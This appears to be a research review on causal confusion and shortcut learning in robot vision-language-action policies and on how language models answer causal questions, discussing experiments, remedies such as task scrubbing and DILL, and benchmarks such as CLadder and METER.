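A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its designers usually start from a model that already connects images with text, hoping the robot will understand instructions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained several such models on two tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated problems for a robot arm, using a different camera angle for each task, and then swapped the angles. They counted a trial as following the camera angle if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

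| Model | Success with familiar pairs | Success with swapped pairs | Swapped trials that followed the camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

π0 and π0.5 had learned from large collections of robot data before this training, and it did not protect them. SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl, but it still failed 90% of the swapped trials, so a low score on unfamiliar combinations is not enough to prove that a policy is using a shortcut.

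In another simulator, the researchers used background colour as the cue. Unlike camera angle, it does not affect how an arm should interpret its images. The robot had to place a cube on a mat to the left or right. The background was brown in every left-hand demonstration and white in every right-hand one. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of trials with the same pairings. When the backgrounds were swapped, it failed every trial, each time going for the side paired with that background in the demonstrations.

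These datasets were built to contain a perfect shortcut, so the results show what the models do when one is available, not how often that happens. Xing and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem in data that wasn't designed to contain a shortcut. They instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task and the can task came from different parts of the collection, and the researchers attribute the error to the policies relying on what the scene looked like.

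### Whether scale and varied data are enough

Policies trained on Open X-Embodiment learn shortcuts even though it has more than a million episodes, which might be expected to include exceptions to them. Xing and colleagues blame the way the collection is put together, pointing out that some vision-language models generalise well after training on fewer than a million images. They examined 27 of the collection's component datasets and found that each had far less visual variety than ordinary image datasets, and that the components barely overlapped. A policy can therefore often tell from the look of the room which laboratory made a recording, and so which tasks are likely.

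Their mathematics makes this more precise. *Mutual information* measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another, and *entropy* measures in bits how much a variable varies. For two equally large datasets that share no values of u or v, and in which u and v are independent within each dataset, the mutual information as a share of the average entropy of u and v is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each dataset. If each dataset has one object and one camera angle, C is 0 and the share is 1. With four equally common objects and four angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the share falls to a third.

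Variety within each dataset therefore weakens the shortcut. But the mutual information stays at one bit however large C becomes, because the camera angle still identifies the dataset a recording came from. Removing that bit requires overlap between the datasets.

The experiments fit this account. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added recordings of a third object filmed from both angles, success with the original two objects rose to 75%. The new recordings contained none of the swapped pairs, but they made the instruction necessary because the camera angle alone no longer determined what to do. A policy could still have fitted the data by following the instruction for the third object and relying on the camera angle for the other two, but training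 did not produce that policy.

More variety in training can also make a policy generalize worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles in simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence in favour of varied data. The researchers trained a pair of simulated arms to pass a red cube from one to the other while six irrelevant cubes always stood in the same places. ACT, a standard imitation method, succeeded in 89% of trials in this scene but in only 23% after the researchers removed the six cubes. When the training scenes always had six extra cubes but in varying positions and colours, success without them was still only 34%. When the number of extra cubes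 also varied evenly from one to six, it was 91%, although training never included a table with none. Training had to vary the number of cubes because that was what changed in the test.

Recording such variety is expensive, so Tong and colleagues used a video model to repaint real recordings with new backgrounds and lighting while keeping the movements. On a physical robot that had to pick up a toy against a new background, π0 succeeded in 5% of 20 trials when trained only on real recordings, and in 85% when the training data included repainted ones. Success in the familiar setting also rose, from 40% to 70%.

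Adding more generated data did not keep helping. In a separate test of how well π0 predicted recorded movements, its robustness score was 60 with two generated recordings for every real one, 37 with three, and 54 with four. The researchers interpret the drop at three as a sign that the data lose coherence at that ratio. But the score rose again at four, so a simple threshold seems unlikely, and some of the variation may be chance.

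Using a larger or generally better model does not reliably solve the problem either. Gerigk and colleagues replaced the part of SmolVLA that processes images and text with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average score on general benchmarks of the models they tried. The new robot policy often followed the camera angle, while the original, smaller SmolVLA did not. They also mention π0.7, a larger system from 2026 whose developers improved generalisation by changing the data, model and training together, but they did not test it.

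Varied training data can be enough to keep a policy from following the wrong feature if it separates the shortcut from the cause. This assumes that somebody knows which features to vary or can vary all of them.

### Taking the shortcut away

Covering the dashboard fixes the driving policy because the engineer knows that the dashboard light is a shortcut and that the view of the road contains everything needed to drive. Most inputs are harder to judge. Deleting the record of recent positions, for example, removes the clue to the driver's last action but also the information about speed. Gerigk and colleagues likewise object to permanently removing a camera, because another task may need it.

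A milder proposed method is called *task scrubbing*. During training, a small extra network is trained to predict the task from the image features alone. Its error signal, with the sign reversed, is then used to change the image features so that they predict the task less reliably. The instruction remains reliable, so the policy comes to use it more.

When the camera angles were swapped, this raised π0's success rate from 0% to 48% and cut the share of trials in which the policy followed the angle from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss on familiar pairs. For π0.5, it worked in only two of three training runs, and average success on familiar pairs fell from 66% to 45%. In the background test, π0.5's success on familiar pairs fell from 97% to 57%.

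After the training, a simple classifier could still recover the task from the image features, so the training had changed what the policy used without removing that information. Penalising the policy for attending to images worked much less well. It raised the measured influence of language above 90%, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped trials.

Task scrubbing also needs a strength setting. The researchers chose it for each model partly by measuring success on swapped pairs. An engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is has no swapped pairs to test on, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing the setting from familiar data alone is an unsolved problem.

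### Predictors that stay stable across environments

An engineer who can't name a shortcut may still be able to detect it, because its relation to the right answer can change between training environments. *Invariant prediction* is a method for finding features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every training environment. A well-known version is invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019.

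Suppose the background matches the correct side in 95% of one laboratory's recordings and in 70% of another's, while the instruction determines the correct side in both. A learner that accepts only rules that are equally reliable in both laboratories will keep the instruction and reject the background, even though nobody told it that backgrounds don't matter.

This fails if the shortcut is also stable. A background that matched 95% of the time in both laboratories would pass. Fragmented data is worse, because if one laboratory records only left-hand tasks against a brown background and the other only right-hand tasks against a white one, the rule "brown means left, white means right" is perfectly accurate in both. The brake light also passes, because it predicts continued braking in every city where humans drive the cars.

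Invariant prediction can also reject a true cause. If the people operating the robot in one laboratory make more mistakes, the relation between instruction and action differs between laboratories, even though the instruction causes the action in both. The method therefore assumes that the shortcut varies between environments while the causal mechanism stays the same. This assumption is difficult to check from the recordings.

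A designer can create the environments instead of relying on luck. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DILL, which alters the camera angle, background, camera type or image quality in a clip of a robot at work. One network learns to give all versions of the clip nearly the same code, a list of numbers that should describe the task but not the appearance. A second network learns a code for the appearance, and an added training term keeps the two codes statistically separate. The robot's policy then learns to predict the task code of the next few frames and chooses its actions partly from that prediction.

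The main test was LIBERO-Plus, which changes the appearance of LIBERO's scenes. None of the policies had trained on its altered images. The table gives success rates in per cent for DILL, for the strongest existing model in the comparison, and for a control trained on DILL's altered clips by ordinary behavioural cloning.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Average of the four changes |
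|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Control | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

The control matched DILL on unchanged scenes and used the same varied data, but it averaged 31 points lower under the four changes, so varied data alone doesn't explain DILL's result. OpenVLA-OFT was better than DILL on unchanged scenes and under new lighting and backgrounds. It did worse overall mainly because it almost always failed when the camera moved.

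DILL's training altered the same broad kinds of appearance that LIBERO-Plus changes, so we can't tell from its score how it handles other kinds. A test on a physical robot gives slightly more evidence, because it included moving shadows, changing backgrounds and clutter in front of the scene, which the altered clips had not. DILL succeeded in 82% of those trials and an ordinary cloned policy in 64%. In another physical test that swapped camera angles, DILL followed the command in 80% of trials, compared with 30% for the ordinary policy. A version that used the task code of the current frames instead of predicting future ones scored 83%, so separating task from appearance, rather than prediction, removes the shortcut.

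The weakness is that someone has to specify in advance what counts as appearance. Kim and colleagues note that a background pattern may be irrelevant to one task but relevant to another, and that their method does not address shortcuts in object layouts or instruction wording. Tong and colleagues cite work in which similar training methods made image classifiers more sensitive to backgrounds.

### Trying out the candidates

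The remedy in de Haan and colleagues' paper doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut. If an observation has n features, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. The researchers represent each graph as a mask G, a list of ones and zeros that says which features to keep. A single network learns a policy for every mask:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

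Here X is the observation, and ⊙ means multiplying each feature by its mask value, which is one or zero. Each training step uses a new random mask, so the network learns to do as well as it can with the features that remain.

In the next stage, the robot chooses among the masks by running the policy for one mask through a whole episode and recording the total reward. After each episode, a linear regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, and the robot tries promising masks more often. In the driving example, masks that keep the light and drop the pedestrians lead to crashes, so the light soon gets a low weight. Because the regression shares information between masks, the robot doesn't have to try all 2ⁿ. If an expert is available, the program can instead ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

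On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the true causes, and the resulting policies performed nearly as well as networks that had never seen the previous action. This took tens of episodes, while a rival method that also learns by acting needed about 1,500 on Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then eliminated the performance loss caused by the extra symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking the expert worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the games.

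They also tried to find the causes of the expert's actions from the recordings alone. This can work under other conditions, but it failed in MountainCar, where the car's position and speed follow exactly from its previous state and the previous action. Once a statistical test accounts for that earlier state and action, position and speed add almost no information about the expert's next action, so the test wrongly indicates that neither is a cause.

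The masks work only if each feature is either a cause or a shortcut. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's features, so that every number combined causes and shortcuts, the reward after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165.

Chen and colleagues argue that robots can do without this separation. Their method, Causal-ACT, applies the masks to 153,600 image features of the ACT policy and searches for a good mask over 50 rounds of trials. When the six irrelevant cubes were removed, it passed the red cube in 82% of trials, compared with 23% for plain ACT. They prove that the action is a well-defined function of its causes, but not that a mask over mixed features can isolate those causes. A randomly chosen mask scored 48%, so much of the gain came from training with masks rather than from finding the right one.

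The paper also doesn't state whether the extra cubes were on the table during the search. A policy that relies on the brake light fails as soon as it drives, so it can be identified by its low reward. A policy that relies on the extra cubes does well while they are present, as plain ACT's 89% shows, so its reward in that scene would give little basis for rejecting it. If the researchers ran the search without the extra cubes, the shortcut could be detected from the rewards, but Causal-ACT then had practice in the test conditions that plain ACT never got.

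## How language models answer causal questions

The robot policies in the previous experiments learned from recordings, which show what an expert did but seldom why. Language models learn from text, which often states outright what causes what. This gives a model at least three ways to answer a causal question correctly:

- **Recall.** The training text contained the answer, or the whole causal graph, and the model reproduces it.
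- **Inference from meaning.** The model has never met this particular system, but the names of the variables suggest how such things usually work.
- **Calculation.** The question supplies a causal graph and some facts or probabilities, and the model works out the answer from them.

Suppose someone asks whether lighting the lamp in the corridor will open the door. A model trained on the building's manual can recall that it won't. Another can guess this from the words, because signal lamps seldom drive motors. A third can infer it from a graph in the question, where no arrow leads from the lamp to the door. All three answer no, but only the third would change its answer if the graph showed a light-operated relay between the lamp and the door.

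### Causal parrots

Judea Pearl has long argued that machines that learn only patterns from data cannot answer questions about new interventions. The causal hierarchy results support him when the data are observational. On social media he called large AI models "castles in the air" with no foundations. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) started from that remark in *Causal Parrots* and asked why language models still get some causal questions right.

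They explain that text offers a way around the theorem. A researcher who records the altitude and temperature of many towns needs further assumptions to conclude that altitude lowers temperature, but someone who reads an encyclopedia finds that conclusion already stated. A system that predicts words processes the encyclopedia's sentence as one more observation, even though the sentence describes the result of an intervention.

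The paper makes this precise with the *meta-SCM* (SCM stands for structural causal model). One model is meta relative to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. The example is a real correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which presumably arises because rich countries have more of both. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide whether a country is rich, likes chocolate and has a talent for research. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and likes chocolate, and it wins many prizes if it is rich and has the talent.

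In the first model, a quarter of all countries win many prizes. The share is half among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, because all of them are rich. Giving chocolate to every country would leave the overall share at a quarter, but records of chocolate and prizes alone cannot establish this. A second model has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of the first model, as an encyclopedia might print it. Someone who observes that value sees that the graph has no arrow from chocolate to prizes, and can conclude that the overall share would stay at a quarter if every country were given chocolate.

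This construction proves that meta-SCMs exist and explains how a system trained only to predict text could answer questions about interventions without contradicting the theorem. The parrot claim goes further. It holds that a language model gives a correct causal answer only because the training text contained that fact and repeating it minimised the training error. Zečević and colleagues call this a conjecture. To prove it, they would have to identify the meta-SCM behind the training text, then show that the causal facts are the answers training favours most and that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and their experiments address only the third. The paper's opening statement that language models "cannot be causal" is therefore stronger than anything the paper proves.

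Another problem with the conjecture is that text contains methods as well as facts. A textbook that works through twenty adjustment problems shows a procedure for solving others, in addition to the twenty answers. A model that had learned the procedure could apply it to a graph that nobody had drawn before. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the question would supply the causal assumptions.

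In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers gave models short chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 such questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, although an early version of the questions was online before GPT-4's training. In another set of 15, some questions used invented nouns such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions that used only invented nouns, and its two mistakes were on questions with real-world terms. Six yes-or-no questions are weak evidence, but GPT-4 could not have learned what a Quab causes from an encyclopedia.

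### What the names give away

The most impressive early results came from questions about pairs of variables. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models were good at identifying which of two variables was the cause, given little more than their names. This task suits recall and inference from the meanings of the names. For example, someone who knows what "altitude" and "temperature" mean can work out that altitude is the cause without seeing any measurements.

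Separating the two requires a system whose graph the model has not memorised. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) tested GPT-5-nano, a small model, on five published causal graphs. They asked it whether pairs of variables had any causal relationship, direct or indirect. Separately, they told it to assume a relationship and asked for the direction. Both questions covered only links that some statistical algorithms had proposed and on which the algorithms disagreed. They also gave it a short label for each network and, with no other information, asked it to write out the graph from memory.

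| Network | Subject | Direction correct | Existence correct | Graph from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | causes of breathlessness | 100% | 68.4% | almost perfect |
| Sports | football results | 100% | 91.7% | 2 of 15 arrows |
| SimSUM | respiratory disease | 100% | 76.0% | 5 of 16 variables |
| Property | property investment | 83.9% | 43.9% | no arrows |
| Alarm | patient monitoring | 82.8% | 52.2% | no answer |

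The model had evidently memorised Asia, a small network that appears in many textbooks, and left out only one summary variable when reproducing it. It could not reproduce the Sports or SimSUM graphs, yet it answered every question about direction in them correctly. It may still have memorised parts of those graphs, but the simpler explanation is that it inferred the directions from what the variables mean, for example that goals decide the result of a match.

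The model was much worse at deciding whether a relationship existed, averaging 66.4%, than at deciding its direction, where it averaged 93.3%. Variable names are better evidence about direction because many pairs make sense in only one direction. Whether two variables are connected depends on the details of the system. In the Alarm network, for example, one variable records a kinked breathing tube and another a pulmonary shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. A kinked tube impairs ventilation, so a well-informed reader might expect it to contribute to a shunt, but the network has no causal path between the two. Tench and Demeester suggest that such modelling choices account for some of the errors.

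High scores on famous graphs can therefore mislead. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, report that a method based only on a language model had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. The same method scored 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease that experts drew up after the model's training data ended. Memory of the Asia graph probably explains part of the difference, but the new graph is also harder. The five experts disagreed about much of it, and an arrow needed support from only two of them to be included.

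In the researchers' tests of memory, GPT-4 could list every variable in the Alarm network from the network's name alone. It was worse at identifying how the variables were connected, scoring only 0.49 when it was given the variables and asked for the arrows between them.

In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that language models can infer causal relations without recalling them. In their method, GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, then revises it using discrepancies found by statistical tests on data. To check for memorisation, they replaced the names with neutral labels such as X1, reworded the descriptions while keeping their meaning, and removed the name of the dataset. On a set of weather and ecosystem measurements, F1 was 0.75 before these changes and 0.79 after. On a simulated chemical plant, they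 removed the descriptions altogether, and F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07.

So the method needed the meaning of the variables but not the original wording. GPT-5.2 also failed to complete sentences from the papers that contained the graphs, or to identify those papers from the variables. KaPatel and colleagues work for the company that develops the method, and their scores are for the whole procedure, including the statistical tests. For the chemical plant, even with full descriptions, the method scored 0.21, only slightly above the 0.18 of the best purely statistical method.

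### Why a good guess is still a guess

Inference from meaning helps to choose between wirings that fit the same log. Someone who knows what lamps and switches usually do will suspect that the switch is the cause before doing any experiment. Statisticians call such knowledge a *prior*. Srivastava and colleagues used a language model's graph as a prior for a standard statistical algorithm. This raised the score on the Alzheimer's graph from 0.54 to 0.67, which was higher than either method achieved alone.

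Tench and Demeester combine eight statistical algorithms with an expert, which can be a language model. The algorithms propose graphs, and the method accepts any link that most of the graphs contain. Otherwise, it asks the expert whether the link is plausible. It also asks the expert for a link's direction when the algorithms disagree about it. The expert cannot add links that no algorithm found. In simulations with experts of varying reliability, consulting one began to improve the results at about the point where the expert did better than chance.

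A prior has the most influence where there are no data to correct it. If a switch labelled DOOR MOTOR drives the door in 95% of buildings, a model that relies on the label will be right in those buildings and wrong in the other 5%, however often someone repeats the question. A more capable model would have learned the usual pattern better and might be more confident in the wrong answer. These cases matter most for planning, because when an electrician has moved the cables, a robot needs the causal graph of its own corridor instead of the typical one.

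### Calculating from a graph and numbers

A question that tests calculation has to contain everything needed for the answer. CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates such questions. It picks a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and adds a yes-or-no question. It computes the correct answer using the rules of causal inference. The questions cover associations, interventions and counterfactuals.

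A question in the style of CLadder might say that the power switch directly affects the lamp and the door, that the door is open 10% of the time when the power is off and 90% when it is on, and ask whether turning the power on will increase the chance of an open door. The calculation takes three steps:

1. No arrow points into the switch, so there is no back-door path from the switch to the door.
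2. The effect of the intervention therefore equals the ordinary conditional probability, and P(open | do(on)) = P(open | on) = 0.9. In the same way, P(open | do(off)) = 0.1.
3. The difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is positive, so the answer is yes.

But one can also answer yes without the graph, just by seeing that the second number is larger than the first. This comparison gives the wrong answer when the question, on the same graph, is whether lighting the lamp will increase the chance of an open door. The door is open 18% of the time when the lamp is dark and 82% when it is lit, so comparing the numbers again gives yes. The correct answer is no, because the correlation comes entirely from the switch.

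*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of CLadder's questions about average treatment effects are of the first kind. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even in questions with as many as seven probabilities.

They generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to a range of models. They also trained a *random forest*, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question, certain phrases, and the first, second and last probabilities. The random forest had no representation of the causal graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were allowed a medium amount of reasoning before answering.

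| What the question asks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of an outcome | 49.4 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 93.8 |
| Correlation between two variables | 53.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| How one cause bears on another, given their effect | 40.4 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 92.2 |
| Whether a correlation in selected cases is causal | 55.6 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Average effect of a treatment | 74.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
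| Whether to adjust for a variable (74 questions) | 40.5 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 62.2 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 63.9 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Effect that bypasses an intermediate variable | 55.3 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 81.2 |
| Effect that runs through an intermediate variable | 55.4 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 52.1 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 48.6 |
| **All questions** | **55.5** | **91.7** | **94.7** | **86.8** |

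GPT-3.5 scored barely above chance and its successors appear almost expert, but the random forest reached 86.8% without any causal inference. It got every question about selected cases right because the wording alone determines those answers in CLadder. The answer is always no when the question asks whether X affects Y, and always yes when it asks whether X does *not* affect Y.

Clarke and colleagues think the language models probably learned such patterns from copies of CLadder data, which have been on public websites for years. Four open models that had probably not seen the data scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The smallest improved about as fast as one ten times its size, which is more typical of learning a pattern than of learning to reason.

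In the same table, however, the random forest was at chance on questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, while GPT-5.5 scored 94%, so those surface features cannot explain GPT-5.5's score. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered only 70% of these questions correctly, and 81.4% of all questions. Its training data were presumably the same with and without reasoning, so something in the written reasoning made the difference. The model could be using the reasoning to calculate answers, although reasoning may also help a model apply a learned pattern more reliably.

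CLadder's public files include versions of its questions with nonsense words and versions whose causal relations contradict common sense. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the first and 95.2% on the second, about the same as on the ordinary questions, so meaningful names do not explain the scores. It passes the renaming test on these causal questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly did on planning problems.

### Removing parts of the question

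Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the causal graph, the background conditions or both from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models were probably not doing causal inference. But a competent statistician who had to answer without the graph, and simply compared the numbers, would also lose little accuracy on questions like these. The experiment shows that CLadder rarely requires the graph, but not whether models use the graph when they have it.

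Next, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. When only one number is missing, however, an informed guess can beat 50%. A reader who sees that the door is open 82% of the time when the lamp is lit can bet that the missing figure is lower. If both numbers were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, betting this way would win 75% of the time. The result with every number removed is more informative. The 432 questions about selected cases don't need numbers, but they can account for only about two of the points. Familiar variable names or learned patterns must account for most of the rest.

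The most damaging test deleted one word or word fragment at a time from questions about overall probabilities, with 100 runs for each deletion. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly in its original form, but was almost always wrong when the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question it was right only 8% of the time, and several single deletions each raised this to almost 100%. None of these deletions affects the calculation. The model appears to have answered without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raises its score on this type of question from 75% to 99%, so the test may exaggerate how fragile the model is when it reasons at length.

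Models that can calculate the answers should also do well on similar questions from another source. CounterBench is a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%.

Clarke and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, but it is hard to reconcile with their own explanation. If the leading models owed their CLadder scores to the same patterns as the random forest, some of the benefit should have carried over, as it did for the four open models trained on CLadder, which scored 59% to 72%. It is also odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly. The prompt for the commercial models asked for a one-word answer, and something about this set-up may have hidden differences between them.

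### Causes in ordinary prose

People rarely supply a graph and a list of probabilities when they ask causal questions outside a benchmark. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,145 passages of ordinary prose, each with three multiple-choice questions. The first is about what caused an event, the second about what a new action would do, and the third about what would have happened if something had been different. One sample passage describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while the heart muscle died. Its questions are what deprived the heart of blood, what a procedure to open the artery would achieve, and whether earlier detection would have limited the damage.

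| | Cause | New action | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

With five options per question, guessing would score 20%. All three questions use the same passage, so a harder text cannot explain the decline. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the third question rose to 77.5%, still well below human performance.

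To build the test, Li and colleagues kept a pair of events only if three language models agreed, without seeing the passage, that neither event inherently causes the other. This makes the questions hard to answer from the meaning of the events alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still identified about 93% of the causes, so they can read an unfamiliar causal link from a text. But GPT-5 was one of the three models used for filtering, so the remaining pairs were ones where its expectations didn't help. The pairs weren't filtered against people's expectations in the same way, which may explain some of the gap between GPT-5 and people.

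Each wrong option represents a particular kind of mistake. When Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, got the cause wrong, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On questions about what would have happened, half of its errors were statements with no support in the text, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question. For the patient with the blocked artery, an unsupported answer might be that the procedure would halve the risk of death. That could be true of such procedures in general, but the passage doesn't say so. A model that chose this answer would be relying on what usually happens instead of the facts about this patient.

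The low scores on METER are compatible with the high scores on CLadder because the tasks differ. In CLadder, a model is given the causal structure, answers yes or no, and can use shortcuts to reach the right answer. In METER, it has to extract the structure from prose and reject four options written to look plausible. Some of METER's difficulty comes from careful reading rather than causal inference. In a follow-up experiment, marking the relevant sentences improved scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

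Model size also affects performance on some causal questions more than others. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the versions with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters both scored about 87% on identifying causes. When asked what would have happened, the larger model scored 61% and the smaller one 43%. Finding a stated cause and working out the consequences of a change seem to be partly separate abilities.

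### Which sceptical claims survive

Pearl's objection applies to a machine that has only observational data, but not to language models, whose training text reports the results of experiments and whose prompts can contain a causal graph. A model may still fail to use this information, but the hierarchy theorem doesn't imply that it must.

The strict parrot conjecture is that every correct answer repeats a causal fact from the training text. This is hard to maintain, because GPT-5-nano correctly answered every question it was asked about causal direction in two networks that it couldn't recite. A defender could reply that the model was repeating more general facts, such as that infections cause fevers. But if using any general knowledge counts as repetition, the conjecture also applies to human experts and no longer distinguishes recall from inference.

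There is good support for a more modest sceptical claim, that correct answers to causal questions, even thousands of them, are poor evidence of causal calculation if names or surface patterns lead to the same answers. The random forest is stronger evidence for this than any argument about what language models are.

A better test could use pairs of questions like the two about the corridor, with the same numbers and wording but different graphs, so that the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model that only compared the numbers would then get exactly half the questions right, and invented names would prevent models from inferring answers from what the names mean. The test would need to let models reason before answering, since requiring a one-word answer may hide what they can do. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping any program that generates such questions private,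 or at least training a simple classifier on its public questions and comparing every language model with that classifier.

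## Learning causal structure by observing, by intervening and from explanations

CLadder and METER supply the causal structure in the question, as a graph or in prose. A planner in an unfamiliar building may have to work out this structure for itself by watching the system, acting on it, or reading about what happened when someone else acted on it.

### Three wirings that fit one log

Observing can rule out some causal graphs if we assume that there are no hidden confounders and that no effects cancel exactly. In the corridor's 1,000-day log, a lit lamp predicts an open door overall, but it adds no information about the door once we know whether the power is on.

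Three graphs predict this pattern, but they differ in what happens when someone intervenes:

| Graph | What else changes if someone sets the lamp | What else changes if someone sets the power |
|---|---|---|
| lamp ← power → door | nothing | lamp and door |
| lamp → power → door | power and door | door |
| lamp ← power ← door | nothing | lamp |

The log rules out a fourth graph, lamp → power ← door, which predicts the reverse pattern, with the lamp and the door unrelated overall but related among the days with power.

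Graphs that predict the same independences form an *equivalence class*. Its members cannot be told apart from observations without further assumptions, for example about the form of the equations. Two graphs are in the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same meeting points, where arrows from two unlinked variables point into a third. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 classes. The fourth graph is alone in its class, so observations could have been enough to identify it. The largest class contains the six graphs that link every pair, and for these the log does not determine the direction of any arrow.

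Setting the power distinguishes all three graphs in the table, but setting the lamp cannot distinguish the first from the third, no matter how many times the experiment is repeated. The choice of experiment therefore matters as well as the number of experiments.

Text can supply the graph itself, a record of observations or the results of other people's experiments.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

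Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system can learn to experiment from recordings of an expert. Each recorded episode had a new random causal graph with five variables, A to E. The expert, a computer program, first set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then had to raise one specified variable as high as possible, and used its experimental results to choose the best action. A neural network learned to imitate the expert by behavioural cloning and never acted during training.

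In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E, so a network that had memorised which variables affect E would have chosen wrongly. The trained network ran its own experiments and then earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more often than those of four simpler rules, such as picking the variable most correlated with the target.

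The network also learned which experiments to run. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had never occurred in training. It did much worse when the researchers removed the experiments from both training and testing, or replaced them with observing.

A second set of tasks used objects on a screen that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determined the reward, but the agent was not told which. It had to pick up the object that was unique in that feature, and could first alter objects and see which choices were rewarded. During training, the network also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that the relevant feature was shape and that this object was uniquely square. Networks without this extra task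 did not learn or generalise as readily.

Explanations helped even when the recordings did not show which feature earned the reward. In one experiment, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so these features always occurred together, as task and camera angle did in the earlier robot experiments. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the object with the unique texture. The explanations supplied the information missing from the recordings, so a false explanation would presumably have led a network to the wrong feature just as reliably.

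The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example episodes, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. The model could discover by experiment that the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers chose the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than how it usually behaved.

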